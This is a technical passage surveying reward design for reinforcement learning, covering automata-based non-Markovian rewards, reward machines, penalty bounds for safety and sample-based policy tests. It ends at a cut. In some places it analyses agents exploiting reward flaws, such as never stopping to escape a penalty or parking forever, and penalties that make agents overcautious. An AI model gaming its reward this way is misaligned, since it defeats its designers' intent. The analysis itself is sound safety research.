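**If any policy produces only acceptable traces, every optimal policy under this reward does too. If no policy does, no reward of any kind is an only-good solution.**

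For the first part, the expected return of a policy is minus its violation probability. A policy that produces only acceptable traces therefore has an expected return of 0, the highest possible, so every optimal policy must also have an expected return of 0.

For the second part, any reward on a finite set of traces has at least one optimal policy. If every policy sometimes produces an unacceptable trace, this optimal policy does too.

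"Any policy" here includes policies that depend on the whole run so far. A Markov reward can be an only-good solution only if some Markov policy produces only acceptable traces, so the two criteria differ on exactly the problems that require memory. The forgotten coin is one of these problems, so the 0/−1 reward solves it.

The designer can build the 0/−1 reward from verdicts alone, without knowing a policy that works, which the earlier penalty construction for Markov rewards required. The 0/−1 reward is also a separating solution, even for the exclusive-or task, because it scores the combination of actions instead of adding up a score for each. If the designer supplies a consistent partial order over traces, an order-preserving solution also exists. The designer can list the traces from worst to best, consistent with that order, give tied traces the same position, and use the positions as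 returns.

### The cost of storing everything

Standard learning algorithms need a Markov reward. The simplest way to get one is to make the whole history part of the state, but this makes the state space very large. In a process with 10 states and 4 actions, each step adds an action and a next state, so it can extend a history in up to 40 ways. After 5 steps, there are up to 40⁵ = 102,400,000 traces from a single start state. A policy that depends on the history must specify an action for each of up to 2,625,641 histories shorter than 5 steps, while a Markov policy specifies one for each of at most 41 combinations of state and time step.

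Most of this information is unnecessary if the verdict follows a simple rule. For example, one bit is enough to record whether the cart ever went through the waiting room. In general, two histories of the same length that end in the same state can share an enlarged state if each possible continuation would get the same verdict after either history. The practical problem is finding what to store without going through all the histories.

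### Formulas about the past

*Rewarding Behaviors* (Bacchus, Boutilier and Grove, 1996) automated this for rewards written in a temporal logic, a formal language for statements about time. The logic adds four operators to "and", "or" and "not": "previously" (one step ago), "once" (at some point so far), "always" (at every point so far) and "since". The agent receives a formula's reward at every step where the formula is true. Because the formulas refer only to the present and past, the agent never has to wait to find out whether it has earned a reward.

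Let G mean that a robot is delivering coffee at this step, and C that someone is asking for it. Small changes to the formula then reward different behaviour:

| Formula | Steps at which the robot earns the reward |
|---|---|
| G | every delivery |
| G and not previously (once G) | the first delivery only |
| G and once C | every delivery from the first request onwards |
| G and previously (not G since C) | the first delivery after a request |

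The third formula would reward a robot for ten deliveries after a single request, even though it looks like a reward for responding to requests. The fourth would reward only one delivery in that case.

The algorithm decides what to store by working out what must have been true one step earlier for each formula to be true now. Suppose the formula is "Q is true now and P was true two steps ago", and P and Q are the only features of a state, so the original process has four states. Every enlarged state must record whether P was true one step ago, because the next reward may depend on it. If Q is true now, the enlarged state must also record whether P was true two steps ago, because the current reward depends on that. The two states without Q therefore become two states each, and the two with Q become four each, for a total of 12.

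Bacchus and colleagues prove that an optimal policy for the enlarged process gives an optimal policy for the original problem. The agent can follow it without extra sensors, because it can update the stored information from the ordinary states it observes. If the formulas have a combined length of L, the simplest version of their algorithm multiplies the number of states by at most 2^L. Exponential growth is sometimes unavoidable. If a reward depends on whether P was true exactly n steps ago, the agent has to store the last n values of P, which have 2^n possible combinations.

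### From a formula to a Markov reward

*Specifying Non-Markovian Rewards in MDPs Using LDL on Finite Traces (Preliminary Version)* (Brafman, De Giacomo and Patrizi, 2017) uses linear dynamic logic on finite traces, a more expressive logic whose formulas are read forward from the start of a trace. It combines temporal operators with regular expressions, the patterns programmers use to search text. In a pattern, a semicolon means "followed by", an asterisk means "repeated any number of times, including none", and "true" matches any step. The formula `⟨ρ⟩φ` means that the trace can follow the pattern ρ to a point where φ holds. The formula `[ρ]φ` means that φ holds at every point the trace can reach by following ρ. Each step of the trace contains a state and an action, so formulas can mention both.

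Three of their examples are about an office robot:

- `[true*](request → ⟨true*⟩coffee)` means that after every request, coffee arrives at the same step or later.
- `[true*]([openDoor]closeDoor)` means that whenever the robot opens a door, it closes it at the next step.
- `⟨((¬restricted)*; permission; (¬restricted)*; restricted)*; (¬restricted)*⟩end` is meant to ensure that the robot has permission before it enters a restricted area.

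Whether a trace satisfies these formulas can depend on where the run ends. A robot that opens a door on its last step violates the second formula, because no step remains in which to close it. The third formula is stricter than its description. Each repetition of the pattern allows only one step inside the restricted area, so a robot that stays for two steps needs a second permission. If the designer would accept a two-step stay on one permission, the formula is wrong, and an agent that satisfies it may give up good traces unnecessarily.

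The construction turns a formula φ with reward r into a Markov reward in four steps:

1. Translate φ into an automaton, a finite machine that reads the trace one step at a time and accepts it if φ is true. At this stage the automaton may have several possible next states. Its size is at most exponential in the length of φ.
2. Make the automaton deterministic, so that it has exactly one next state at each step, and merge equivalent states. Making it deterministic can cause a second exponential increase.
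3. Form the product of the automaton and the environment. A state of the product is a pair (q, s), where q is the automaton's state and s is the environment's. The environment's part changes with the original probabilities, and the automaton's part changes according to what it reads.
4. Give the agent r whenever the automaton moves to an accepting state.

For several formulas, the designer runs one automaton for each and adds up the rewards.

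The worst-case size of the automaton is doubly exponential, roughly 2^(2ⁿ) for a formula of length n. For n = 5, that is more than four billion. But Brafman and colleagues say that most automata are manageable in practice. The coffee formula needs only two automaton states, one for when a request is outstanding and one for when none is. In the example with 10 states and 5 steps, adding the automaton state increases the combinations of state and time step from at most 41 to at most 82, whereas there are more than two million histories.

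As described so far, the agent earns r at every step where the trace up to that point satisfies φ. To let a designer judge the complete trace once, at the end, Brafman and colleagues add an action called "stop", which makes a new proposition, "done", true and ends the run. They also replace φ with "done and φ". Read literally, the new formula is always false, because the logic evaluates it at the first step, before "done" becomes true. The intended condition is that φ holds for the whole trace and the run has ended.

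An agent that can choose when to stop may also exploit that choice. With the 0/−1 reward, an agent that has already broken a rule could avoid the penalty by never stopping. A cart could satisfy "never go through the waiting room" by stopping at the dock. A fixed horizon prevents both problems if "stop" is unavailable until after step H and is then the only action. Each trace then has a return of 0 if it is judged acceptable and −1 if it is not.

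### One bit for the coin

In the coin example, the agent names the result in a state m that is the same for heads and tails, so no Markov reward on the original states can guarantee a correct answer. Adding one bit to the state fixes this. The bit starts at 0 and changes to 1 when the process leaves "heads".

| State | Bit | Action | Next state | Next bit | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| start | 0 | wait | heads or tails, ½ each | 0 | 0 |
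| heads | 0 | wait | m | 1 | 0 |
| tails | 0 | wait | m | 0 | 0 |
| m | 1 | say "heads" | end | 1 | 0 |
| m | 1 | say "tails" | end | 1 | −1 |
| m | 0 | say "heads" | end | 0 | −1 |
| m | 0 | say "tails" | end | 0 | 0 |

The bit splits m into two states, and the reward now depends only on the current state and action. The only optimal policy outputs "heads" when the bit is 1 and "tails" when it is 0, so it never produces an unacceptable trace. The agent has to observe the bit or keep track of it.

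An automatically constructed automaton may have more states than necessary. A designer could write the coin rule as two conditions: if heads occurs, the agent says "heads" at some point, and if tails occurs, it says "tails" at some point. The smallest deterministic automaton for this formula has nine states because it must also classify sequences in which the coin lands both ways or the agent gives both answers. Brafman and colleagues prove that if the automaton for each reward formula is minimal, combining them adds no redundant states. But their proof covers every possible sequence of inputs, including many that a given environment can't produce. Building the product forward from the start state avoids creating combinations that never occur.

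### Reward machines

A designer can also define the automaton without writing a formula. A reward machine, which Toro Icarte and colleagues introduced in 2018, is a finite-state machine that reads high-level events and outputs rewards. A separate labelling function identifies which events occur at each step.

Parac, Nodari and colleagues (2026), in *Robust Reward Machine Learning and Execution in Noisy Environments*, illustrate this with a robot that has to fetch coffee and take it to an office. It moves on a grid of 12 by 9 cells, some of which it must avoid. The machine has four states:

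- The robot has not fetched coffee yet.
- The robot has coffee but hasn't reached the office.
- The robot has delivered the coffee (the accepting state).
- The robot has entered a forbidden cell (the rejecting state).

The robot earns 1 when the machine moves to the accepting state. The robot's position and the machine's state together determine the reward. The machine's state is needed because arriving at the office earns a reward only if the robot has coffee. There are at most 108 × 4 = 432 combinations of position and state, however long the run is.

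Suppose the designer accepts only runs that deliver the coffee. The machine can then implement the 0/−1 reward by giving −1 if the run ends in any state except the accepting one. But a learner would get no information until the end, a problem that Brafman and colleagues also raise about rewards for complete traces. Without discounting, the designer can give the −1 as soon as the machine enters a state from which it can no longer accept, such as when the robot enters a forbidden cell. Each unacceptable trace still receives −1 once, so returns and optimal policies stay the same.

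### Learning a machine from noisy traces

To draw a machine, the designer must know the rule behind the verdicts. Software can instead infer a machine from traces that someone has already judged. Most such methods assume that the agent detects every event correctly. Parac and colleagues' method, Prob-IRM, allows for unreliable sensors but still assumes that the agent learns for certain, at the end of a run, whether it reached the goal, failed irrecoverably or did neither.

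Even a good sensor can be misleading when an event is rare. Two of the 108 cells contain coffee machines. Suppose that the sensor is right 99% of the time, both in these cells and elsewhere. When it reports coffee, the probability that the robot is really at a coffee machine is

(0.99 × 2) / (0.99 × 2 + 0.01 × 106) ≈ 0.65,

if all cells are equally likely beforehand.

Prob-IRM therefore does not commit to a single account of what happened:

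1. During a run, the agent keeps a probability for each state of the current machine and updates these probabilities after every sensor reading. Its policy depends on them as well as on its position.
2. After the run, the method draws ten possible event sequences from the noisy trace, including each event with its estimated probability.
3. A program that learns logical rules from examples searches for the machine with the lowest score. The score is the length of the machine's rules plus a penalty for each sequence that the machine classifies wrongly. The program can therefore ignore a few odd sequences if explaining them would make the machine much more complicated.
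4. The agent trains with the new machine. When the machine's predictions no longer match the verdicts well enough on average, the method learns another.

The experiments used three tasks on randomly generated grids: fetching coffee, fetching coffee and mail, and visiting four places in order. In the main tests, only the sensors for the first required events were noisy, with a confidence of 100%, 90% or 80%. Prob-IRM took longer to learn than an agent with a correct handcrafted machine but performed about as well, except on the four-place task at 80%, where one difficult set of maps lowered the average. A method that ignored sensor noise did well with perfect sensors but much worse with noisy ones. An agent that used a recurrent neural network for memory instead of a machine failed to solve any of the tasks consistently.

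At 80% sensor confidence, agents did well on sequences of up to three places, worse on four and much worse on five. Parac and colleagues attribute this decline to the chance of recording a successful run without sensor errors, which falls exponentially with task length. In the four-place task at the same confidence, learning the rules took 27% of the training time on average and up to 75%.

The learned machine did better than the handcrafted one in a test where all the sensors for the coffee task were noisy. The handcrafted machine could move straight from its first state to acceptance if coffee and office appeared together. False readings added a little to the estimated probability of success at each step, and a run ended once that probability was high enough. This error grew more slowly in the learned machine. So a machine that represents the designer's rule correctly may still work badly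 with unreliable sensors.

Prob-IRM also uses potential-based shaping, with higher potentials for machine states closer to acceptance. The shaping sped up learning on the coffee task. But these potentials don't fall to zero when a run ends, so the usual guarantee that shaping preserves the optimal policies doesn't automatically apply.

The experiments measured the agents' average return, not how often a learned machine accepts a trace the designer would reject. The 0/−1 theorem requires the machine to be right about every trace the agent can produce. If the machine accepts even one unacceptable trace, an agent that is optimal for the machine may produce it. Prob-IRM can correct such an error when a run's verdict contradicts the machine, but a machine that is consistent with all the runs so far may still be wrong about the next one.

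### What other formalisms can express

Subramani and colleagues rank reward machines strictly above Markov rewards in their comparison of 17 formalisms. One formalism ranks at least as high as another if, in every environment, it can produce every ordering of policies that the other can. Reward machines rank at least as high as Markov rewards because a Markov reward is a reward machine with a single state.

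In the endless version of the exclusive-or task, the designer ranks π₁₂ and π₂₁ equally and puts them above π₁₁ and π₂₂, which are also equal. Only the reward machine can express this ordering. A Markov reward cannot, because it gives the two pairs the same total value. A reward machine with two states can store the agent's latest action and give a reward of 1 whenever the action in s₁ differs from the one the agent has just taken in s₀. The two acceptable policies are then worth γ/(1 − γ²) each, and the other two are worth 0.

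Reward machines can't express every ordering of policies either. With linear temporal logic, a designer can rank policies by the probability that an endless run satisfies a formula. Suppose the formula is "the agent presses the button at some point". A policy that presses with probability p at each step satisfies it with probability 1 for any p above 0, but with probability 0 if p is 0. A reward machine with discounted rewards can't reproduce this jump, because a tiny change in the policy changes its value only slightly. With a fixed horizon of H steps, the probability of pressing the button is 1 − (1 − p)^H, which changes smoothly with p, and an automaton with a reward at the end of the run can represent it exactly.

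A temporal logic formula is either true or false of a trace, so a single formula can't strictly rank three deterministic policies in a deterministic environment. To distinguish several grades of acceptable trace, a designer needs several formulas with different rewards, or a machine that outputs different numbers.

Some preferences can't be expressed by any reward on traces, even one that depends on the whole history. Subramani and colleagues describe a designer who wants a certain trace to occur with at least some probability, such as 0.5, and doesn't care about further increases. A reward high enough to encourage the trace also encourages the agent to make it as likely as possible. To express the threshold, the designer has to apply a function to the return after averaging it over traces.

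The comparison covers only policies that depend on the environment's current state, but an agent with a reward machine normally uses the machine's state too. Subramani and colleagues note that memory changes some of the results. In the coin example, a policy that always answers correctly and one that always answers wrongly have the same expected visit counts, since each answers "heads" in m half the time. Objectives that depend only on expected visit counts therefore can't distinguish the two policies, even though these objectives rank near the top of the comparison. A reward machine can give the first policy a value of 0 and the second −1.

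### How far automata can compress history

Abel and colleagues object that there are too many whole histories to learn from. Automata avoid this problem if the rule for judging traces needs little memory, because the agent can then use an ordinary algorithm on a process with perhaps two or four times as many states.

The objection still holds for arbitrary verdicts. In the example with 10 states, 4 actions and 5 steps, there are 2^102,400,000 possible sets of acceptable traces. A million bits can describe at most 2^1,000,000 of them, a negligible fraction, so almost all sets of acceptable traces have no compact automaton, formula or other short description.

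A designer's verdicts are unlikely to be arbitrary, but even a one-sentence rule can require a lot of memory. Suppose a cart must never enter the same room twice. The automaton has to record which rooms the cart has visited. In a building with 30 connected rooms, there can be up to 30 × 2²⁹, or about 16 billion, combinations of the current room and the set of visited rooms.

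## Chance, penalties and approximate guarantees

A designer who wants quick deliveries will usually start with a reward for speed and then try to rule out the unacceptable trips. The obvious way is to subtract a large penalty c whenever a trace is unacceptable. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues remark that this makes almost any reward aligned. They replace a reward R with

R + c(R_a − 1),

where R_a is the verifier's verdict, so the added term is 0 for an acceptable trace and −c for any other. They call the result trivial and specify only that c is very large.

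How large it has to be depends on what the agent can gain by taking risks. Let J(π) be a policy's expected task return and v(π) its violation probability. Its expected return with the penalty is

J(π) − c·v(π).

The 0/−1 reward from the previous section is the case with no task reward and c = 1. Any positive penalty works there, because the agent has nothing to gain from a violation. With a task reward, the penalty has to be larger than what the agent could gain from a violation.

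### How large the penalty has to be

Let B be the gap between the highest and lowest expected task return of any policy. Suppose that some policy π₀ never produces an unacceptable trace, and that every deterministic policy that sometimes does so has a violation probability of at least p. Then:

**Any penalty c above B/p gives an only-good solution.**

To see why, suppose a deterministic policy π with v(π) > 0 were optimal. It would do at least as well as π₀, so c·v(π) ≤ J(π) − J(π₀) ≤ B. But v(π) is at least p and c is above B/p, so c·v(π) is above B, which is a contradiction. The same result holds for randomised policies, because their expected return is a weighted average over deterministic policies, so a randomised policy is optimal only if every deterministic policy in the mixture is.

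With B = 10 and p = 0.01, the penalty c must exceed 1,000. If a safe policy earns 0 and a risky one earns 10 before penalties, with a violation probability of 0.01, the two tie at c = 1,000, and any smaller penalty favors the risky policy.

Many problems need a smaller penalty than the general bound B/p. Under the reward that led the hospital cart to drive fast and spill one load in ten, the expected returns of its four policies run from 1 to 8.1, so B = 7.1. Since p = 0.1, any penalty above 71 is enough. The actual threshold is 21, because fast driving earns 8.1 and the acceptable policy earns 6, and 2.1/0.1 = 21. The general bound is higher because it covers cases where the acceptable policy has the lowest task return of all. A designer who knows how much task return the acceptable policy gives up can use that number in place of B.

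Often no policy avoids violations completely. Let p* be the lowest violation probability that any policy can attain, and let π* be a policy that attains it. If π comes within ε of the best penalised return, then

J(π) − c·v(π) ≥ J(π*) − c·p* − ε,

and rearranging gives

**v(π) ≤ p* + (B + ε)/c.**

With a perfect maximiser, B = 10 and a penalty of c = 1,000, the violation probability is at most 0.01 above the lowest possible. Getting within 0.001 of that minimum requires c = 10,000. In Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues' terms, the penalised reward is (ε, δ)-aligned whenever δ is at least the right-hand side. If p* is above δ, no penalty is large enough, which is one reason for the "almost" in their remark.

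A larger penalty also helps an imperfect learner less than the formula suggests. Suppose training reliably gets within ε of the optimal return, where ε is 0.1% of the range of penalised returns. For a large penalty c, that range is roughly c, so ε is roughly c/1,000 and ε/c stays near 0.001 however much the designer raises c.

### What the designer has to know

Without discounting, B is at most the number of steps times the difference between the largest and smallest task reward.

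A useful lower bound on p is much harder to find. If the smallest positive transition probability is q, every trace that a deterministic policy can produce has probability at least q^H, so p is at least q^H. With q = 0.1 and H = 20 steps, this guarantees only that p ≥ 10⁻²⁰, and for B = 10 the penalty would have to exceed 10²¹. Standard double-precision arithmetic keeps about 16 digits, so a task return of 10 would be lost to rounding when added to the penalty.

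A designer who will tolerate a small violation probability doesn't need to know p. If p* = 0, a penalty of (B + ε)/δ keeps the violation probability of every ε-optimal policy at or below δ. The designer still needs to know that p* is 0, and can find out by solving the decision process with the 0/−1 reward alone.

The exact guarantee also depends on having finitely many deterministic policies. Suppose the cart can drive at any speed x from 0 to 1, earns x for the task and spills the load with probability x². If a spill carries a penalty c of at least ½, the best speed is 1/(2c), and the cart spills with probability 1/(4c²), which is tiny for large c but never 0. *CSPO* (2026) describes a related problem with penalties on the amount by which an expected cost exceeds its limit. If the penalty function is smooth, such as a square, matching the constrained problem exactly typically requires an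 infinite coefficient. The paper adds that large coefficients make training noisier and can make agents overcautious.

Agents that earn a bonus for randomness, which is often used to encourage exploration, have the same problem. Suppose an acceptable action earns 0, an unacceptable one earns 10 minus a penalty c, and the bonus is the entropy of the agent's choice. The optimal policy then takes the unacceptable action with probability 1/(1 + e^(c−10)), which is about 0.00005 at c = 20 and positive for every c. *Viability of Future Actions* (2025) proves an approximate guarantee for such agents: for any positive tolerance, all sufficiently large finite penalties make the optimal policy safe to within that tolerance.

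### A published relative of the bound

Nangue Tasse, Love and colleagues (2023), in *ROSARL*, derive a penalty of the same form for undiscounted tasks in which entering an unsafe state ends the run. They call it the Minmax penalty. Apart from a cap at the lowest task reward, it equals

(R_min − R_max) · D/C,

where R_min and R_max are the lowest and highest task rewards. D, the diameter, is the longest expected time that any policy takes to finish from any state. C, the controllability, measures how much two policies must differ in their chance of ending safely. The range of rewards times D plays the part of B, and C plays the part of p. According to their theorem, an agent whose reward for unsafe states is below this number minimises its probability of reaching them, whatever the task rewards are.

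The theorem needs three corrections. First, the range of rewards has to include the value 0. Otherwise, if every step has reward −1, the formula gives a range of zero width, even though a two-step safe route earns less in total than a one-step unsafe one. Second, C has to ignore pairs of policies that are equally safe, or it would be 0 in any building with two safe routes. Third, the theorem's second half, that any milder penalty makes the optimal policy unsafe, is false in general. If the safe ending earns 1 and there is nothing to gain elsewhere, the optimal policy is safe without a penalty.

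D and C are hard to measure, so their algorithm estimates the penalty during training. It sets the reward for unsafe states to the lowest value estimate the agent has formed so far minus the highest. This leaves out C, but they argue that in a random environment the penalty will still grow as accidents lower the value estimates.

The first test of the learned penalty used a small grid with lava, where a random action replaced the agent's choice a quarter of the time. Among fixed penalties between 0 and 5, large ones slowed learning and small ones led to unsafe policies, while the learned penalty balanced speed and safety reasonably well. In a harder simulated task, a robot had to reach a goal among hazards, and any collision ended the run. Three standard algorithms, two of them designed for constraints and set to a cost limit of zero, produced policies that earned high returns but kept colliding.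 The learned penalty greatly reduced the failure rate, but it also lowered returns and led to behaviour that the paper describes as very risk-averse.

### Delayed penalties

Discounting raises the required penalty, because an accident may happen long after the decision that made it inevitable. *Safe Value Functions* (Massiani, Heim and colleagues, 2021) studies deterministic systems that run forever, and assumes that failure happens within T steps of becoming unavoidable. Under that assumption, some finite penalty makes every optimal controller safe and best at the task among safe controllers, and all larger penalties do too.

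Their formula for a sufficient penalty contains the factor 1/γᵀ. For T = 20, this is about 8 if γ = 0.9 and about 27,000 if γ = 0.6. They therefore advise penalising the earliest sign of an inevitable failure. In one of their examples, a robot can drive off a shelf and break on the floor. A penalty for crossing the edge can be much smaller than one for hitting the floor.

The task reward matters as much as the delay. They simulated a satellite that fails if it crashes or drifts out of radio range, with γ = 0.6, and computed the penalty needed for three task rewards:

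| Task reward | Penalty needed |
|---|---|
| 1 at the target state, 0 elsewhere | any positive number |
| 1 near the target distance, at any speed | 111 |
| −1 at high speed, plus a cost for using the thruster | 136 |

The second reward credits the satellite for passing the right distance even when it is already bound to fail. The third takes away more reward the longer the satellite flies, so failing quickly can score better than flying on. In both cases, the penalty for failure has to be about a hundred times as large as an ordinary reward to offset a flaw in the task reward.

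The sign of the optimal return can show whether a penalty has worked. If the task rewards are shifted so that every policy's expected task return lies between 0 and B, and the penalty c is greater than B/p, then a deterministic policy that ever violates has a negative expected return, and one that never does has a return of at least 0. A policy with no violations therefore exists exactly when the best attainable return is at least 0. *Searching for Optimal Runtime Assurance via Reachability and Reinforcement Learning* (2023) proves a similar result for choosing when a backup controller should take over. It shows that if the optimal value under the changed reward is non-negative, the optimal policy is also the best safe one.

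### Penalties, limits and strict priorities

A penalty trades off violations against task return. The designer could instead limit the violation probability and maximise task return within that limit, which makes the problem a constrained Markov decision process. Another option is a lexicographic objective, which ranks policies by violation probability first and uses task return only to break ties.

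Suppose the hospital cart has three speeds and can't avoid spills completely:

| Speed | Task return | Violation probability |
|---|---|---|
| slow | 5 | 0.01 |
| medium | 6 | 0.02 |
| fast | 10 | 0.10 |

The three kinds of objective lead to these choices:

| Objective | Choice | Task return | Violation probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| penalty below 50 | fast | 10 | 0.10 |
| penalty from 50 to 100 | medium | 6 | 0.02 |
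| penalty above 100 | slow | 5 | 0.01 |
| limit of 0.05 | medium 62.5% of the time, otherwise fast | 7.5 | 0.05 |
| limit of 0.005 | none exists | – | – |
| violations first, then task | slow | 5 | 0.01 |

(The cart is indifferent between two speeds at penalties of exactly 50 and 100.)

No penalty reproduces the limit of 0.05. At c = 50, medium and fast both have a penalised return of 5. The mixture in the table is then optimal, but so is always driving fast, which breaks the limit. When c is just above 50, the cart always drives at medium speed and gives up 1.5 of task return. Massiani and colleagues prove the general point with a two-state example. A duality theorem guarantees that, for some penalty, at least one optimal policy solves the constrained problem, but not that every optimal policy does. They conclude that penalties alone are unsuitable when the designer allows a non-zero risk.

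With a limit of 0 this difficulty disappears, because the constraint just forbids some actions and leaves an ordinary decision process. The only-good demand is a limit of 0 that every optimal policy must satisfy.

A limit has its own drawbacks. It may be impossible to meet, as 0.005 is here. Shakerinava and colleagues point out that even when the limit can be met, the best policy may have to randomise and may depend on where runs start. The limit permits some risk, and the agent takes that risk wherever it gains the most reward, which changes with how often runs begin in each state.

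The lexicographic objective doesn't require the designer to choose a number, and it always has a solution in a finite process. However, no amount of task return can compensate for even the smallest increase in risk. If the cart can also park at the dock, and the designer counts an undelivered load as acceptable, the cart will park forever. A penalty above 500 has the same effect. A designer who uses either method should therefore check what the agent can achieve by doing nothing.

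Learning with strict priorities is also awkward because estimates of two violation probabilities will almost never be exactly equal, so the task may never affect the choice. Shakerinava and colleagues mention earlier work that deals with this by allowing a little slack in each objective.

They also illustrate the comparison with a path to a target that runs near an unsafe region. The lexicographic path goes round the region, while the penalised path cuts through it. But the penalised path does this only if the penalty is small enough. Suppose the region is a disc and the risk is the length of path inside it. Going round the edge is at most π/2 times as long as cutting straight across, so any penalty above π/2 − 1, or about 0.57 per unit of length, makes the penalised path go round too.

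### When one number isn't enough

A large enough penalty can imitate a strict priority in one finite process because there is a smallest difference in violation probability to outweigh. A designer might want a preference that holds in every environment, including ones with arbitrarily small risks. At NeurIPS 2025, Shakerinava and colleagues presented a condition under which no single reward number can express such a preference.

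They call the condition Safety First. There is an outcome so bad that any positive chance of it, however small, makes a gamble worse than every safe alternative. Formally, if o† is the catastrophic outcome and P and Q are any probability distributions over safe outcomes, then

εo† + (1 − ε)P is worse than Q, for every ε > 0.

A single utility function can't rank every gamble that risks catastrophe below every safe outcome if the designer prefers some safe outcomes to others. Suppose two safe outcomes are worth 10 and 9 and the catastrophe is worth −1,000. A gamble that yields the catastrophe with probability ε and the better safe outcome otherwise is worth 10 − 1,010ε, which is above 9 whenever ε is below 1/1,010. Making the catastrophe worse lowers this threshold but doesn't eliminate it. The requirement therefore violates the continuity axiom.

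Their theorem identifies what takes the place of a single utility. Assume Safety First, completeness, transitivity and independence for all distributions, continuity among the safe ones, and at least two safe outcomes that aren't equally good. These conditions hold exactly when the designer's preferences have a two-dimensional utility, compared lexicographically:

- a safe outcome o has utility (0, u(o))
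- a catastrophic outcome has utility (−1, 0)

The expected value of the first coordinate is minus the probability of catastrophe. The second coordinate's expected value is the expected utility from safe outcomes, and it matters only when two options have the same probability of catastrophe.

The example is a small network of states with four steps remaining. Leaving certain coloured states carries a 0.1 probability of catastrophe, and grey states give rewards. From the green state, the high rewards lie to the right but the safer route goes left, so the optimal policy goes left. From the red state, both directions are equally safe, so it goes right for the rewards. Neither the probability of safety nor the expected reward alone would be enough to determine both decisions.

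To extend this to sequences, they add an axiom of memorylessness: an event either leaves the designer's preferences between futures unchanged or makes all futures equally good. Suppose an event has reward r and discount γ, and the future after it has utility (u₁, u₂). The whole sequence then has utility

(u₁, (1 + u₁)r + γu₂).

Since 1 + u₁ is the probability that the future is safe, a reward counts only in runs that don't later end in catastrophe. For example, with no discounting, a reward of 5 before a future with utility (−0.1, 3) gives (−0.1, 7.5), because 0.9 × 5 + 3 = 7.5.

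Shakerinava and colleagues also prove that in lexicographic processes, as in ordinary ones, a single deterministic policy is optimal from every start state. The proof assumes that every coordinate is discounted, but their safety coordinate is not. This doesn't matter when the horizon is fixed, because the designer can compute an optimal policy by backward induction, comparing pairs of numbers at each step instead of single numbers.

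The theorem treats all catastrophes as equally bad, so a broken vase counts as no better than an injury. The paper that proves it also says that objectives which can't be traded off may be uncommon in practice, and that a single reward may suffice when the environment is known and fixed. For a designer who labels traces in one finite process, the penalty bound shows that a single reward suffices with any c above B/p.

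### Reaching a goal on time

Some designers care more about reaching a good state before a deadline than about avoiding a bad one. In *Reward Bound for Behavioral Guarantee of Model-Based Planning Agents*, An, Ding and Du (2024) ask how large the reward for a goal must be to guarantee that an agent reaches it within J steps. They note that engineers often pick a large number such as 9,999, which fails if other states have similarly large rewards.

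Their result rests on several assumptions. The environment is deterministic, the agent's model predicts every reward correctly, no reward is negative, and the agent can reach the goal within J steps and finds the best sequence of actions. The condition is then

γᴶ r(goal) > Σ γᵗ r(sₜ), for every trace that misses the goal.

The left side is the least that a timely arrival can contribute, so every trace that reaches the goal in time earns more than every trace that doesn't. Suppose other states give at most 1 per step, with J = 10 and γ = 0.9. A trace that misses the goal earns at most 6.5, and reaching the goal at the last moment contributes 0.35r, where r is the goal reward, so r must exceed about 18.7.

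This is correct for an agent that makes one plan and follows it. But An and colleagues' agent takes only the first action of its plan and then plans again, so it may never reach the goal. Suppose it looks two steps ahead with γ = 0.9. It can stay for a reward of 1 or go to the goal for a reward of 5, after which it stops. Staying twice earns 1.9, which is less than 0.81 × 5 = 4.05, so the condition holds. But going at once earns 5, while staying and then going earns 1 + 4.5 = 5.5. The agent therefore stays, faces the same choice again and stays again. Planning only up to a fixed deadline solves this, because with one step left the agent chooses between 5 for going and 1 for staying. A goal reward above 10 also solves it, because delaying by one step then loses more than the 1 earned by staying.

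They then consider several goals ranked by preference. As printed, their condition requires each goal's reward to be more than J times the next lower goal's. With discounting, this isn't enough if the agent can collect the lower goal's reward at every step. In the ten-step example, the ratio has to be about 18.7 instead of 10. Three goals would then need rewards of roughly 1, 19 and 350 times the lowest, which is similar to how rewards grow in Tiered Reward.

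The paper contains proofs but no experiments. Its claim that the guarantee is impossible unless the environment is deterministic is too strong. If a coin flip determines which of two corridors is open, and both lead to the goal in ten steps, an agent that sees the result can always arrive on time. The designer can then treat every late trace as unacceptable and use the penalty bound.

Control engineers have tested a similar idea. In *Guaranteeing Control Requirements via Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning*, De Lellis, Coraggio and colleagues (2024) adjust a reward so that the optimal policy brings a system close to its target within a required time and keeps it there. They report that the method worked in simulations of swinging up a pendulum and landing a spacecraft, with both table-based and neural-network learners. *Reinforcement Learning based Constrained Optimal Control* (2025)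 uses a reward for arrival that shrinks with time. It proves that a policy that respects the constraints ranks above any violating policy that arrives no sooner, and that among policies that respect the constraints, those that arrive faster rank higher.

### Checking a policy by sampling

All these bounds concern the reward. A designer who can't compute B or p may prefer to test the trained policy, and Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues prove how many traces the test requires.

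**If a human judges at least log(1/ν)/δ independently sampled traces and finds all of them acceptable, the policy's violation probability is at most δ, with confidence 1 − ν.**

The logarithm is natural. For δ = 0.01 and ν = 0.05, the formula gives 299.6, so 300 traces are enough. For δ = 0.0001 and the same ν, about 30,000 traces are needed.

For the proof, suppose a policy's violation probability v is above δ. The chance that m traces in a row are acceptable is (1 − v)ᵐ. Since 1 − x ≤ e^(−x), this is at most e^(−vm), which is below e^(−δm) and so below ν. (The paper prints the inequality the wrong way round.) The policy therefore passes the test with probability less than ν.

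The theorem doesn't need transition probabilities or access to the reward. It needs only three hundred verdicts from the judge, which a person could give, while a penalty requires a verdict on every run during training, perhaps millions of them. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues see this difficulty in their own remark, since people have an intuitive idea of what is acceptable but can't easily write it as a program.

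However, the test covers only one policy. Under a reward of 0 everywhere, all of the cart's policies are optimal. If training produces "around, then slow", the designer will see 300 acceptable trips out of 300, but another training run with the same reward could produce a cart that always goes through the waiting room. To show that a reward is (ε, δ)-aligned, the designer would have to cover every ε-optimal policy. For a process with 10 states and 4 actions, testing all of the roughly one million deterministic policies with 95% overall confidence takes 1,686 traces per policy, or about 1.8 billion in total.

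Repeated testing weakens the guarantee even for a single design. Suppose a designer retrains after every failed test, and each new policy has a violation probability just above 0.01. Each policy has about a 5% chance of passing a 300-trace test, so the chance that at least one of 20 passes is about 63%. Dividing ν by the number of planned tests restores the guarantee, but 20 tests then require about 600 traces each.

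The traces also have to come from a simulator, because testing for unacceptable traces in the real world could be dangerous. The result therefore holds only as far as the simulator's probabilities match the real ones.

### Harms that the judge misses

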